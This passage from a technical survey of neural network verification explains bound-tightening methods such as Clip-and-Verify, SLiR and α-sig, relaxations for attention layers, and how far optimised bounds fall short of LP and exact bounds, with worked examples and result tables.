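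The drawback grows as the search goes deeper, because each case covers a smaller part of the input region while most of its pre-activation bounds still describe the whole region. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) updates these bounds without repeating the backward passes. It is part of α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won VNN-COMP in 2025.

The method relies on something that every backward pass already produces. Before the verifier reduces a neuron's limits to numbers, it has two linear functions of the input, one below the neuron's value and one above it. These functions remain valid in every part of the region, so the verifier can store them and minimise or maximise them again over a smaller part. For a verifier that splits neurons, the procedure is:

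1. Run the initial passes and store the two linear functions for each unstable neuron.
2. After a split, turn the case into a linear constraint on the input. If the case assumes z ≥ 0, the stored upper function of that neuron must be at least 0.
3. Shrink the input box to fit the constraints, which Zhou and colleagues call relaxed clipping.
4. Recompute l and u from the stored functions over the smaller box.
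5. For selected neurons, recompute l and u subject to the constraints themselves, which is called complete clipping.
6. Bound the output with the new limits.

A verifier can also split the input box instead of neurons. The constraint then comes from the previous output pass, which gave f(x) ≥ a·x + c. The property already holds wherever a·x + c ≥ 0, so only inputs with a·x + c ≤ 0 still need to be checked. Both halves of a split box inherit this constraint.

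Relaxed clipping has a closed form. For a constraint a·x + c ≤ 0, let m_i be the smallest value that the terms other than a_i·x_i can add up to over the box. If a_i is positive, then

x_i ≤ −(c + m_i)/a_i,

and if a_i is negative, the same expression is a lower limit. For one constraint, this gives the smallest box that contains every remaining input. On a network with hidden layers of 4,096, 2,048 and 100 neurons, recomputing the limits from the stored functions took 0.3 seconds per case, while repeating the passes could take 10.

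Complete clipping minimises a stored function a·x + c subject to a constraint g·x + h ≤ 0. By duality, the answer is

max over t ≥ 0 of min over x in the box of [(a + tg)·x + c + th].

This is a concave function of t alone, with kinks only where an entry of a + tg is 0. The program sorts the kinks and finds the one where the function stops rising, which gives the maximum without a step size. With several constraints, it optimises one multiplier at a time. One pass may miss the optimum, but any non-negative multipliers give a valid bound. In a test on an aircraft collision-avoidance network, a round took 0.0028 seconds on a graphics processor, with an average error of 0.00085. The commercial solver Gurobi, limited to ten iterations, took 2.47 seconds, with an average error of 0.0007.

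### A worked example of clipping

Zhou and colleagues illustrate both methods on the function f = ReLU(z1) − ReLU(z2), where

z1 = x1 − 7x2 + 6 and z2 = 5x1 − x2 − 7,

with x1 in [−1, 2] and x2 in [−2, 1]. Initially z2 has limits −13 and 5. Consider the case z1 ≤ 0, in which the first neuron is off. If the limits of z2 stay the same, its chord allows an output of 5, and f could be as low as −5.

The constraint x1 − 7x2 + 6 ≤ 0 shrinks the box to x1 ≤ 1 and x2 ≥ 5/7. Over this box z2 is at most −19/7, so the second neuron is off. Complete clipping gives the exact upper limit of z2, which is −3, and lowers the upper limit of z1 to 0, so both neurons are off and f = 0 throughout the case.

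With relaxed clipping alone, Zhou and colleagues get a bound of −2, because the smaller box still allows z1 to range from −2 to 2 and they keep its slope at 1. A slope of 0 would give 0 and prove the case without complete clipping. Clipping and slope tuning therefore complement each other. (The property is false in the other case. At x1 = 2 and x2 = 1, f is −1.)

### Results with Clip-and-Verify

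The first tests used three sets of VNN-COMP problems for which the verifier splits the input box. The lsnc set concerns the stability of neural controllers, acasxu contains the collision-avoidance networks, and nn4sys contains networks used in computer systems. Times are totals over the properties proved.

| Set | Cases, no clipping | Cases, relaxed | Cases, complete | Seconds, no clipping | Seconds, relaxed | Seconds, complete |
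|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| lsnc | 142.3 million | 66.4 million | 5.3 million | 115 | 98 | 84 |
| acasxu | 7.2 million | 2.6 million | 1.5 million | 281 | 150 | 169 |
| nn4sys | 4.4 million | 2.3 million | 2.1 million | 1,581 | 1,166 | 2,846 |

Complete clipping always left the fewest cases, but it was fastest only on lsnc. On nn4sys it removed few cases beyond those that relaxed clipping had already removed, and it took more than twice as long. Clipping added only one proved property, from acasxu, which timed out without clipping and took less than 10 seconds with it.

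The difference was larger on two stability problems for a simulated quadrotor, with a time limit of three days. Without clipping, the verifier finished neither problem. On the smaller one, relaxed clipping took 58 hours and complete clipping took 22. On the larger one, only complete clipping finished, after 29 hours.

Clipping also helps β-CROWN prove a few more properties when the verifier splits neurons. The number rose from 119 to 126 on a CIFAR-100 set and from 135 to 140 on a set of small ImageNet pictures. On CNN-A-Adv, one of the CIFAR-10 networks from the earlier table, the share of certified images stayed at 45.5 per cent, but the average number of cases fell from 12,621 to 1,037 and the average time fell from 5.3 to 1.4 seconds.

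Applying complete clipping to every neuron is often too slow, so Zhou and colleagues choose neurons by a score. The score multiplies the chord's height at z = 0 by a term that is positive only if the neuron's average coefficient is negative, so neurons whose loose chords affect the output score higher. The best number of neurons to clip depends on the network. On the CIFAR-10 network CNN-A-Mix, clipping the top 20 neurons per layer reduced the average number of cases from 6,109 to 4,462 and left the time unchanged at 4.2 seconds. Clipping all neurons reduced the number of cases to 1,882 but took 8.2 seconds. On lsnc, clipping all neurons was fastest.

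## Slopes and tangent points for smooth activations

The previous sections covered slopes only for ReLUs, whose lower line passes through the origin at any slope. Smooth activations such as the sigmoid, tanh and GELU have no straight pieces, so a verifier can tilt both the upper and the lower line. When it tilts a line, it must also shift the line up or down to keep it on the correct side of the curve.

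### A tangent point in place of α

If the activation σ(z) is convex between l and u, the chord is the best upper line and every tangent is a valid lower line. If it is concave, the chord is the best lower line and every tangent is a valid upper line. The sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), is convex for negative z and concave for positive z. When l < 0 < u, both lines can be tangents, but not every tangent is valid. An upper line that touches the curve at a positive point must also be on or above the curve at l.

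GELU multiplies z by the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. It is convex between −√2 and √2 and concave outside that range, so it needs more cases. Kern, Manino and colleagues (2026), in *Encrypted Neural Networks without Overflows*, give it three parameters: one tangent point for the lower line and two for the upper line, one in each concave region.

A simpler activation, HardSwish, allows a calculation by hand. It equals z²/6 + z/2 for z between −3 and 3. Suppose a verifier needs a lower bound on

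HardSwish(x) − x/3, for x in [−1, 1].

This function equals x²/6 + x/6, so its true minimum is −1/24, at x = −1/2. A lower line with slope m touches HardSwish at z = 3m − 3/2, and its formula is

mz − 1.5(m − 1/2)².

Slope 1/3 gives the line z/3 − 1/24 and a certified bound of exactly −1/24. Slope 1/2 gives the line z/2 and a bound of −1/6. If a program changed the slope from 1/2 to 1/3 but kept the old offset of 0, it would report a bound of 0, which is above the true minimum and therefore unsound.

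The ReLU's gradient formula, w·ẑ, needs one change for smooth activations. If t is the point where the line touches the curve, the derivative for fixed pre-activation bounds is

∂F/∂m = w(ẑ − t).

Here w is again the neuron's coefficient, and ẑ is the estimated value entering the neuron at the minimising input. Each small step moves the touching point towards ẑ. In the example, at slope 1/2, t = 0 and ẑ = −1, so the derivative is −1 and the search lowers the slope.

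### Why the smallest area need not give the best bound

Many verifiers also use the area rule for smooth activations. The area under a line is the width of the interval times the line's height at the midpoint, so for a convex curve the tangent at the midpoint is the best lower line under this rule. In the HardSwish example, this tangent has slope 1/2 and gives a bound of −1/6, while the true minimum is −1/24. The line that gives the exact answer leaves a larger area between itself and the curve.

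The area measures the average gap over the interval and, as with the ReLU, does not depend on which input minimises the bound. Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026) argue in *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification* that proving a classifier robust depends on how tight the bounds are at the input where the correct label has the smallest lead. Nobody knows that input in advance, so they tune the bounds for each property.

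The area rule is still useful when a tool has to choose lines before the property is known. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) uses the integral of the gap to prepare a table of points for splitting each activation's interval.

### A closed formula for the sigmoid

Chevalier and colleagues express the offset of a sigmoid's tangent as a function of its slope. Since the sigmoid's derivative is σ(1 − σ), a tangent with slope α touches the curve at

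t = ± arccosh(1/(2α) − 1),

and its offset is σ(t) − αt. The positive solution lies on the concave side and gives an upper line, while the negative one gives a lower line. For α = 0.2, t is ±0.962, the upper line is 0.2z + 0.531 and the lower line is 0.2z + 0.469.

The range of valid slopes depends on l and u. With l = −2, the upper line 0.2z + 0.531 is valid because it equals 0.131 at l, above the sigmoid's value of 0.119. With l = −3, the line equals −0.069 at l, below the sigmoid's value of 0.047, so it is not an upper bound. The steepest valid upper line meets the curve at l and is tangent to it further right. This line has no closed formula, so the program α-sig replaces the sigmoid with a quadratic approximation, solves that exactly and repeats the process from the new point.

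α-sig computes these limits once, before the search. The search is then the same projected gradient ascent as for ReLUs, with the formula supplying each new offset.

The tests compared α-sig with α-CROWN on random networks with four sigmoid layers, after 300 steps each. With 500 or 1,000 neurons per layer, α-sig's bounds were tighter in all 20 tests, but only by 0.03 to 1.06 per cent. With 5 or 10 neurons per layer, its bounds ranged from 33 per cent looser to 28 per cent tighter, and most were looser. α-sig took its pre-activation bounds from interval arithmetic, while α-CROWN computed tighter ones. Chevalier and colleagues attribute α-sig's looser results to this difference. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of the bounding lines.

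α-sig was 8 times as fast on the largest networks and 360 times as fast on the smallest. Much of the difference on small networks is probably overhead, since α-CROWN took about 37 seconds whether a layer had 5 neurons or 100.

### SLiR: choose a slope, then shift the line

A formula for one activation does not help with the next. α-CROWN uses hand-written relaxations for some functions and breaks others into elementary operations, each with its own relaxation. Kern and colleagues avoid both approaches with a method called SLiR, short for shifting-based linear relaxations. For any slope m, the lowest valid upper line is mz + b(m), where

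b(m) = max over z in [l, u] of [σ(z) − mz].

The lower line uses the minimum instead. The procedure is:

1. Compute l and u for every neuron.
2. If σ′(z) = m has a closed-form solution, use that formula in step 4. Otherwise, enclose the activation between two piecewise linear functions, called envelopes.
3. Choose starting slopes that make the enclosed area small, using 100 steps of gradient descent.
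4. Compute the offsets for the current slopes.
5. Run the backward pass, update the slopes by its gradient and return to step 4.

Step 4 is easy with a closed form, because a differentiable function reaches its maximum on an interval either at an end or where its derivative is 0. The program only has to compare the values of σ(z) − mz at l, u and the points where σ′(z) = m. For the sigmoid with m = 0.2, Chevalier and colleagues' formula gives these points as ±0.962. If l = −3 and u = 3, the largest value occurs at l, and the offset rises from 0.531 to 0.647, which makes the line valid but loose. Any slope is sound in SLiR because the shift corrects for it, whereas this slope would be an error in α-sig.

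Functions such as GELU and Mish, which is z·tanh(ln(1 + e^z)), have no such closed form. SLiR first approximates the curve with straight segments, making each as long as possible while keeping the error at about 0.0001. It then shifts each segment far enough to guarantee that it does not cross the curve. During the search, SLiR needs to check only the ends of the segments to find a valid offset.

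The certainty comes from the Piyavskii algorithm, which requires a Lipschitz constant L, a limit on how steep the function can be. Between two sampled points, the function cannot fall below the lines that descend from them with slopes −L and L. These lines form a sawtooth below the function. The algorithm samples next at the lowest point of the sawtooth, repeating until the sawtooth is close enough to the function. It then returns the sawtooth's lowest value, which is a valid lower bound on the function even if the algorithm stops early. Running this for every neuron at every gradient step would be too slow, so SLiR builds the envelopes once, before the search.

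### Why free slopes were unstable

At first, Kern and colleagues let gradient descent choose any slope. On a CIFAR-10 network, the search was supposed to reduce the sum of the certified upper bounds, but the sum jumped after the first step at learning rates of both 0.05 and 0.1. Although the slopes were sound, many gave needlessly loose lines.

For example, the derivative of HardSwish rises from 1/6 to 5/6 on [−1, 1]. The lower line with slope 5/6 is 5z/6 − 1/6, which touches the curve at z = 1. The lower line with slope 1 is z − 1/3, which touches the curve at the same point but is lower everywhere else on the interval. Increasing the slope further lowers the line even more everywhere except at z = 1.

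SLiR therefore limits each slope to those that occur on the convex hull of the activation's graph between l and u, using the top of the hull for an upper line and the bottom for a lower line. Kern and colleagues prove that any line with a slope outside this range can be replaced by one that is tighter throughout the interval, except possibly at one end. By Lyu and colleagues' theorem on tighter lines, this replacement cannot loosen the output bound if the pre-activation bounds come from the same lines. SLiR estimates the hull from sampled points, but an error in the estimate affects only tightness, because the offset still guarantees soundness.

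The limits greatly reduced the jump, but the search remained sensitive to the learning rate. The permitted slope ranges can be narrow and differ between neurons. In one example with the LogLog activation, 1 − e^(−e^z), the slope had to be between 0.057 and 0.125, so a change of 0.05 would cross most of the range. For an unstable ReLU, the range is always 0 to 1.

The remedy was to optimise a different variable θ, which can take any value, and set

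m = m_min + (m_max − m_min)/(1 + e^(−θ)).

A step in θ now changes the slope in proportion to the width of the slope's allowed range and cannot move the slope outside that range. With this transformation, the bounds improved consistently even at the higher learning rate. However, the slope changes very little with θ near either end of its range, so a search that starts there moves slowly.

The effect on the number of proofs was smaller than one would expect from the curves. Full SLiR certified 360 of 600 MNIST problems with six activations. Optimising the slopes directly within the hull limits reduced this to 346, and keeping the transformation but allowing every slope between the activation's smallest and largest derivative reduced it to 340. LogLog fell from 32 proofs to 24 and 25 respectively, which accounts for 8 of the 14 proofs lost in the first case and 7 of the 20 in the second.

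### Where the factor of 7.8 comes from

Kern and colleagues report that SLiR verifies up to 7.8 times as many properties as state-of-the-art methods. The table gives the number of certified images out of 100 for each MNIST network. The second column gives the number of images for which an attack found no misclassified input, so no verifier could certify more. Paulsen and Wang's (2022) example-guided method prepares its lines in advance and does not tune them.

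| Activation | No attack found | Example-guided | α-CROWN, tuned | SLiR, starting lines | SLiR, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AtanSq | 88 | 16 | 3 | 18 | 25 |
| GELU | 92 | 70 | 70 | 72 | 75 |
| LiSHT | 95 | 11 | 9 | 81 | 86 |
| LogLog | 85 | – | – | 23 | 32 |
| Mish | 92 | 28 | 6 | 63 | 66 |
| Swish | 86 | 74 | 47 | 76 | 76 |

The factor of 7.8 matches the result for LiSHT, z·tanh(z), where SLiR certified 86 images and the example-guided method certified 11. SLiR certified 81 of its 86 before gradient descent, so nearly all of the gain comes from better starting lines. Gradient descent mattered more for AtanSq, where it added 7 images, and LogLog, where it added 9.

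The gains on CIFAR-10 were small. SLiR certified at most two more images per activation than the example-guided method, and no method certified any for LiSHT.

SLiR has little advantage where α-CROWN already has a good relaxation to tune, because a poor starting line matters less if the search can reach better ones. On a sigmoid network with six layers of 500 neurons, α-CROWN certified 27 images before tuning and SLiR's closed-form version certified 29, but both certified 33 after tuning. On a similar tanh network, they certified 10 and 16 before tuning and 20 and 21 after. With GELU, Kern, Manino and colleagues found that their relaxation was significantly tighter than α-CROWN's at the start, but the difference after tuning was minimal.

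SLiR also needs less code than α-CROWN, with 154 lines rather than 1,340 for the relaxations of activations that both tools support. But for most of the MNIST networks, SLiR's tuned runs took 1.4 to 1.9 times as long as α-CROWN's. Mish was an exception because α-CROWN breaks it into many operations, which makes the network deeper and the backward passes slower.

### Can two numbers beat gradient ascent?

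Gradient ascent tunes every neuron's lines separately. *Automated Design of Linear Bounding Functions for Sigmoidal Nonlinearities in Neural Networks* (König, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) instead searches over two numbers shared by the whole network, a starting point s and a multiplier ψ. Each upper line's tangent point starts at s. If the tangent is not a valid bound, the program multiplies the point by ψ until the tangent is valid. Lower lines follow the same rule with negative starting points.

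For each image, a program called SMAC tried 150 pairs of these numbers. SMAC fits a statistical model to the bounds from earlier pairs and uses it to choose the next pair, so it needs no gradients. The baseline was CROWN's default settings, which find tangent points by binary search. The default also included α-optimisation on sigmoid networks, but the software did not yet offer this for tanh.

König and colleagues report that the average certified lower bound improved by 25 per cent over this baseline. This figure is the mean of 16 combinations of network and input region, and it depends heavily on one of them, where the bound rose from −15.6 to −5.5. They count this rise as a 184 per cent improvement because they divide it by the new bound. Dividing by the old bound would give 65 per cent and lower the overall average to about 15 per cent. The number of certified images rose from 252 to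 260 out of 1,600.

Every line that the search produces is a valid tangent or chord, and a verifier that tunes each neuron separately could use the same lines. The shared rule allows far fewer combinations of them than separate tuning does, so the gain does not come from a richer family of lines. For the sigmoid networks, this suggests that gradient ascent had stopped at a bound that could still be improved.

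A local optimum is one possible reason, but too few steps or a poor step size would have the same effect. The pre-activation bounds may also explain part of the gain. SMAC's two numbers set the lines in every layer, including the lines that determine l and u, whereas auto_LiRPA's default tunes only the last layer's bounds. A fair test would be to run joint gradient ascent from both SMAC's and CROWN's lines, with the same number of steps for each.

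The tanh results don't show whether gradient tuning alone would have achieved as much, because the baseline had no tuning. It might have, since gradient tuning doubled the number of images α-CROWN certified on the tanh network in Kern and colleagues' later tests.

König and colleagues also found that SMAC's tangent points cluster more tightly than CROWN's, and suggest there may be an optimal region for them. But some clustering is inevitable, because all the neurons start from the same point and keep it if the tangent is valid.

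### Products in attention layers

Attention layers in transformers multiply quantities that both vary with the input. Each attention score is a sum of products of "query" and "key" entries, and each output is a sum of products of attention weights and "value" entries. To bound a product xy, a verifier needs planes above and below it instead of lines.

For x and y between −1 and 1, two valid lower planes are −x − y − 1 and x + y − 1. They follow from (x + 1)(y + 1) ≥ 0 and (1 − x)(1 − y) ≥ 0. Shi, Zhang and colleagues proved in *Robustness Verification for Transformers* (2020) that no plane has a smaller average gap than these. Huang and colleagues observe that every mixture of the two has the same average gap. On this square, the mixtures are

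α(x + y) − 1, with −1 ≤ α ≤ 1.

The average gap does not distinguish these planes, but the output bounds they give can differ greatly. For example, the true minimum of xy + (x + y)/2 on the square is −1. The original planes, α = −1 and α = 1, give bounds of −2 and −4, while α = −1/2 gives exactly −1.

Huang and colleagues also tried a second family. They constructed a convex quadratic function below xy, which on this square is (x + y)²/2 − 1, and used its tangent planes. This quadratic has a smaller average gap than any plane, but its tangents do not inherit the advantage. If the tangent point has x + y = t, the plane is

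t(x + y) − 1 − t²/2.

For t between −1 and 1, the mixture with α = t has the same slopes and is higher by t²/2. For t outside this range, the mixture with α = 1 or α = −1 is at least as high everywhere on the square. The same holds for other rectangles after shifting and scaling, so the tangent family never gives a better bound than the mixtures.

The experiments used sentiment classifiers with one to three attention layers, trained on Yelp reviews and on SST, a set of film-review sentences. For each example, a binary search found the largest certified change to one word's embedding, the vector that represents the word. The table gives the average of this certified radius, measured in Euclidean distance.

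| Data set and attention layers | Fixed planes | Tangent planes, tuned | Mixtures, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp, 1 | 0.3065 | 0.3179 | 0.3232 |
| Yelp, 2 | 0.2109 | 0.2108 | 0.2213 |
| Yelp, 3 | 0.1300 | 0.1356 | 0.1415 |
| SST, 1 | 0.4657 | 0.4306 | 0.4680 |
| SST, 2 | 0.3291 | 0.3351 | 0.3362 |
| SST, 3 | 0.2706 | 0.2728 | 0.2786 |

Tuning the mixtures raised the average certified radius by 0.5 to 9 per cent. With three layers, one check took up to 100 seconds, compared with 21 for the fixed planes. The tuned mixtures certified a larger radius than the fixed planes in more than 85 per cent of cases. This does not support the stronger claim by Huang and colleagues that their approach verifies 85 per cent of the instances that existing methods cannot.

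The possible mixtures include the fixed planes, yet the mixtures found by the search sometimes did worse. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the search being non-convex. The tangent planes achieved the largest radius on 13 to 20 of the 60 one-layer Yelp examples, depending on how distance was measured. A mixture could always match the tangent planes, so the search probably missed better settings in these cases.

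The starting point may be partly responsible. Huang and colleagues use a sigmoid transformation like SLiR's and start the mixtures at a parameter value of −4. At that value, α is about −0.96 and changes only 7 per cent as fast as it would in the middle of its range. Computing a bound with the fixed planes first, then keeping the better of the two bounds, would at least ensure that the result is no worse than the fixed planes give.

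A verifier can also keep both planes, p and q, and combine them with a ReLU. Their maximum, p + ReLU(q − p), is a bound at least as tight as either plane. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) uses ReLUs to combine alternative planes for attention products. If the verifier then replaces this ReLU with its lower line of slope α, the result is (1 − α)p + αq, again a mixture of the two planes.

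Attention weights also require relaxing the softmax, which turns each score s into e^s divided by the sum of the exponentials of all scores. Most verifiers relax the softmax before applying the coefficients from the later layers. *Vertex-Softmax* (2026) instead computes the exact minimum of the weighted sum of softmax outputs, given an interval for each score. The sum is monotonic in each score when the others are fixed, so its minimum is at a corner of the box formed by the intervals. This removes the relaxation error at the softmax but treats the scores as independent, whereas a backward pass with tuned slopes accounts for their shared dependence on the input.

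## How far optimised bounds fall short in measurements

On the example network, gradient ascent can stop at a bound of −0.15, although the best slopes give 0.1. This shortfall of 0.25 is easy to calculate because the network has only two slopes. Nobody knows the best slopes for a network with thousands, so experiments compare the tuned bound with a number that must be at least as high as the best bound.

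### Capping the possible gain

The most direct cap on a tuned bound is the LP bound that a solver computes from the same pre-activation bounds. The LP bound minus the tuned bound cannot be negative, and it is the most that better output slopes could add. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) derives the same rule for linear programs with extra constraints, where every setting of the slopes and non-negative multipliers gives a lower bound on the program's optimum. If an experiment reports a tuned bound above the LP bound, either the two used different pre-activation bounds or the solver was inaccurate.

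Any single point that satisfies the linear program's constraints gives an upper limit on the LP bound with less computation. The LP bound is the minimum of f over all such points, so it cannot exceed the value of f at any one of them. A verifier can construct such a point by running the network forward from the minimising input, giving each unstable neuron with a negative coefficient the output on its chord and every other neuron its ordinary ReLU output.

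On the ridge of the example network, the minimising input is x = −1. At this input, the inner neuron outputs 0, the outer neuron receives and outputs 1/2, and f is 0.1. The tuned bound could therefore rise by at most 0.25, which is the true shortfall.

This cap can also be too high. For ReLU(x) − x/2 with the optimal slope of 1/2, the bound is 0 and every input is a minimiser. Evaluating the function at x = 1 gives a cap of 0.5, even though the bound can't be improved, while x = 0 gives the correct cap of 0. Getting a tight cap therefore requires searching for a good point, as Bunel and colleagues' descent does.

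An adversarial attack gives an upper bound on the true minimum, because it evaluates the network itself. On small networks, an exact solver can replace the attack. For a toy network in *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (2025), mixed-integer programming gives an exact output range of −33 to 18.89, while interval arithmetic gives −56 to 32.

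### Four causes of a gap

The small examples from earlier sections show each cause of a gap by itself.

- **Too few iterations.** One search on the example network needed 48 steps to prove the property, so a limit of 20 would have stopped it too early.
- **A local optimum or saddle point.** Another search on the same network converged to −0.15, and more steps would not have helped.
- **Shared or restricted slopes.** No shared slope makes the lower limits of both ReLU(x) and ReLU(x) − x exact.
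- **The relaxation itself.** The upper bound on ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2) is 3 for all slopes, but the true maximum is 2.

If the search keeps pre-activation bounds fixed, any looseness in them belongs to the last cause and can account for all of it. *SDP-CROWN* (Chiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that uses semidefinite programming to describe neurons jointly when the inputs lie in a Euclidean ball. In one of its worked examples, the network computes −|x1 − x2| for inputs within a distance of 1 from the point (1, 1). Ordinary bound propagation gives a lower bound of −2 whatever the slopes, and the new method gives −√2, which is the true minimum.

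However, the example takes its limits for x1 − x2 from interval arithmetic, which gives −2 and 2. Backward propagation over the ball gives −√2 and √2. With these limits, the ordinary chords also give a bound of −√2, so the gap in this example comes entirely from the interval limits.

### FROWN against a linear-programming solver

Lyu and colleagues compared FROWN with a linear-programming method in 2019. They measured the certified radius, the largest ε for which they could prove that the classification stays the same. The table gives the average gain in this radius over CROWN when every input can move by at most ε. The sensorless-drive networks detect faults in electric motors.

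| Data set | Layers × neurons | FROWN, ReLU | LP method, ReLU | FROWN, sigmoid | LP method, sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensorless drive | 4 × 20 | 11.27% | 12.38% | 39.08% | 36.21% |
| Sensorless drive | 8 × 20 | 12.95% | 20.66% | 88.62% | 89.59% |
| Sensorless drive | 12 × 20 | 25.05% | 37.28% | 93.06% | 38.22% |
| MNIST | 5 × 20 | 6.52% | 9.89% | 13.94% | 11.11% |
| MNIST | 20 × 20 | 30.84% | 33.75% | 27.01% | 17.12% |
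| MNIST | 5 × 100 | 5.85% | 6.57% | 18.76% | 13.10% |

For ReLU networks, no choice of slopes can give a larger radius than the LP method if the solver is exact, because the LP method uses both lower lines of each triangle and, like LP-ALL, solves linear programs for the pre-activation bounds. FROWN's radius was 1 per cent smaller than the LP method's on the 4-layer motor network, 6 per cent smaller on the 8-layer one and 9 per cent smaller on the 12-layer one. Depth alone does not explain this trend, because the gap was only 2 per cent on the 20-layer MNIST network.

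This ceiling does not apply to sigmoid networks. The LP method used at most three lines on each side of the curve, while FROWN could choose tangents from a continuous range. When results for other distance measures are included, FROWN certified the larger radius in 10 of the 11 sigmoid comparisons that the LP method finished, while the LP method did so in 10 of 11 for ReLU.

In the remaining ReLU comparison, on the 5 × 20 MNIST network with Euclidean distance, FROWN's radius was 2 per cent above the LP method's, which would be impossible if the solutions were exact and the images were the same. On a 5 × 100 sigmoid network with the same distance, the LP method's radius was 23 per cent below CROWN's. Lyu and colleagues suggest that the solver may not have converged or that the random choice of images affected the averages. A shortfall of 1 or 2 per cent is therefore too small to interpret.

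Local optima may not be the only cause of the larger shortfalls either. FROWN optimises the slopes separately for each neuron's limits, so with the best slopes it could in principle match the LP method. But if it misses the best limits in the second layer even slightly, the triangles there are wider than the LP method's. This loosens the third layer's limits, and any error in optimising those limits loosens them further. The final radius depends on all these searches, each of which may have stopped at a local optimum or run out of steps.

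On CIFAR-10 networks with 2,048 neurons per layer, the LP method was too slow to use. FROWN's gains over CROWN were 18 to 38 per cent for sigmoid networks but mostly below 10 per cent for ReLU. On the six-layer ReLU network with Euclidean distance, FROWN's radius was 0.60 per cent smaller than CROWN's. This result isn't good evidence of a local optimum, because these runs tuned neurons in groups, which restricts the slopes, and sampling could explain the difference.

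### α-CROWN against exact linear programs

*SDP-CROWN* includes a more recent comparison that tests α-CROWN and LP-ALL on the same 200 images per network. α-CROWN took 300 steps with Adam, which averages recent gradients and rescales them for each slope. The inputs could move by a Euclidean distance of up to 1 for the first network, 0.3 for the second and 24/255 for the third. The table gives the percentage of images certified, and its last column is for the semidefinite method that certified the most images.

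| Network | No attack found | α-CROWN | LP-ALL | Best semidefinite method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 54 | 1.5 | 9 | 53 |
| MNIST, ConvSmall | 84.5 | 0 | 10 | 81.5 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-C | 47 | 24.5 | 24.5 | 42.5 |

The linear relaxation accounts for most of the gap between α-CROWN and the semidefinite method. On the fully connected network, the semidefinite method certified at least 88 images that LP-ALL could not, so no choice of slopes could have certified them. LP-ALL certified only 15 more images than α-CROWN. The corresponding numbers are 143 and 20 for ConvSmall, and 36 and 0 for CNN-C.

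The 53 per cent certified by the semidefinite method conflicts with a later result. Chiu and colleagues reused the fully connected network and the same distance, but in their comparison the attack left only 50.5 per cent of images unbroken, so either the two experiments differ in some way or one of the numbers is wrong. The conclusion about the relaxation holds either way, since their own method certified 49.5 per cent with branching.

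Even the smaller gap between α-CROWN and LP-ALL has several causes. One is that LP-ALL computes its own, tighter pre-activation bounds, which can make a large difference, as they did on the MNIST network in Wang and colleagues' test of joint optimisation.

Two methods that certify the same percentage of images may still compute different bounds. An image counts as certified only if its bounds are positive for every wrong class, so improving a bound from −3 to −1 doesn't change the percentage. The bounds themselves are more informative. For the fully connected network, *SDP-CROWN* plots the average bound over 90 pairs of an image and a wrong class, and describes LP-ALL as only marginally better than α-CROWN.

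The same caution applies to Chiu and colleagues' results on five networks trained without a limit on how fast their outputs can change. α-CROWN certified between 0 and 5 per cent of images, while the attack failed to break between 53 and 98.5 per cent. They attribute α-CROWN's weakness to "geometric loss", which arises when a box replaces the actual set of values entering a layer. They also state that α-CROWN has no "functional loss", because some slopes attain the exact minimum over the box. This claim covers only a single layer, and it guarantees that such slopes exist but not that gradient ascent finds them.

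### A network where the search cannot be at fault

Networks with one hidden layer are a useful control because their slope optimisation has no inferior local optima and their pre-activation bounds are exact. If the slopes have converged, any remaining gap to the true minimum must come from the relaxation.

Maleki and colleagues tested an MNIST network of this kind with 500 hidden neurons, allowing each pixel to change by up to 0.1. A linear relaxation certified 12.31 per cent of images, their second-order cone method 52.31 per cent, and a semidefinite method 86.15 per cent. An attack failed on 90 per cent of images.

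The exact LP bound may certify more than 12.31 per cent of images, because the program uses Wong and Kolter's relaxation, which is often evaluated with one backward pass instead of a solver. But the cone method includes all the triangle constraints and more, so the exact LP bound can certify at most 52.31 per cent. So on at least 33.8 per cent of images, the network is robust but the triangle relaxation cannot prove it, even with optimal slopes.

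### Measurements with matching limits

*Closing the Loop* (2026) is typical in describing the tuned bounds as "competitive with LP relaxations". Whether this is accurate depends on the limits the linear program uses. Two older measurements described earlier used matching limits.

In a plot by Xu and colleagues, the bound from the optimisation run ended slightly below the bound from the linear program built from the run's own limits. The gap could come from stopping before convergence, reaching a local optimum, or using the same set of slopes for all the bounds.

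The other is Salman and colleagues' comparison of LP-GREEDY with LP-LAST. A search that starts from LP-GREEDY's slopes, uses the same limits and keeps the best bound it finds must end with a bound between the two. On the small, normally trained MNIST network, a search that never improved on its starting slopes would therefore give an average certified ε only 0.0013 below LP-LAST's, while LP-LAST's was 0.0364 below the attack's ε.

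### Two programs with different results

Comparing the bounds from two sound tools can reveal a shortfall without solving a linear program. If one tool proves a tighter bound, the other falls short of the best bound by at least the difference. On the controller-approximation networks in LeCates and Wu's tests, the output intervals had an average width of 43.44 with Luna and 48.53 with auto_LiRPA. auto_LiRPA's intervals were therefore at least 5.09 wider on average than the best joint optimisation allows.

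The cause is harder to establish. On the aircraft collision-avoidance networks, the two programs mostly agreed for intervals wider than about 1 and differed more for narrower ones. LeCates and Wu explain that the bound is nearly flat close to its optimum, which makes the search sensitive to implementation details. They conclude that the programs "converge to different local optima".

They did not check this against an exact solution, and both programs stopped after 20 steps. A flat bound with small gradients would also produce different results if neither search had converged. The programs also treat pre-activation bounds differently. Luna never lets a pre-activation bound become looser than the tightest one it has found, but it computes gradients as if it had used the new bound. Otherwise, a slope that temporarily loosened a pre-activation bound would receive no gradient and could not recover.

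### Starting points, step sizes and optimisers

None of these comparisons varies only the starting slopes or only the number of steps. The step counts range from 20 in LeCates and Wu's tests to 300 in *SDP-CROWN*, so results from different papers are hard to compare. For smooth activations, König and colleagues' search over two shared numbers and Kern and colleagues' tests of learning rates both suggest that such choices matter, but neither experiment isolates the effect of local optima.

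The optimiser can matter as much as the starting point. On the example network, a search that starts from CROWN's slopes, α1 = α2 = 1, and takes plain gradient steps never finds a bound better than −0.15. The table shows the same search with Adam and the learning rate from *SDP-CROWN*, which starts at 0.5 and shrinks by 2 per cent after every step.

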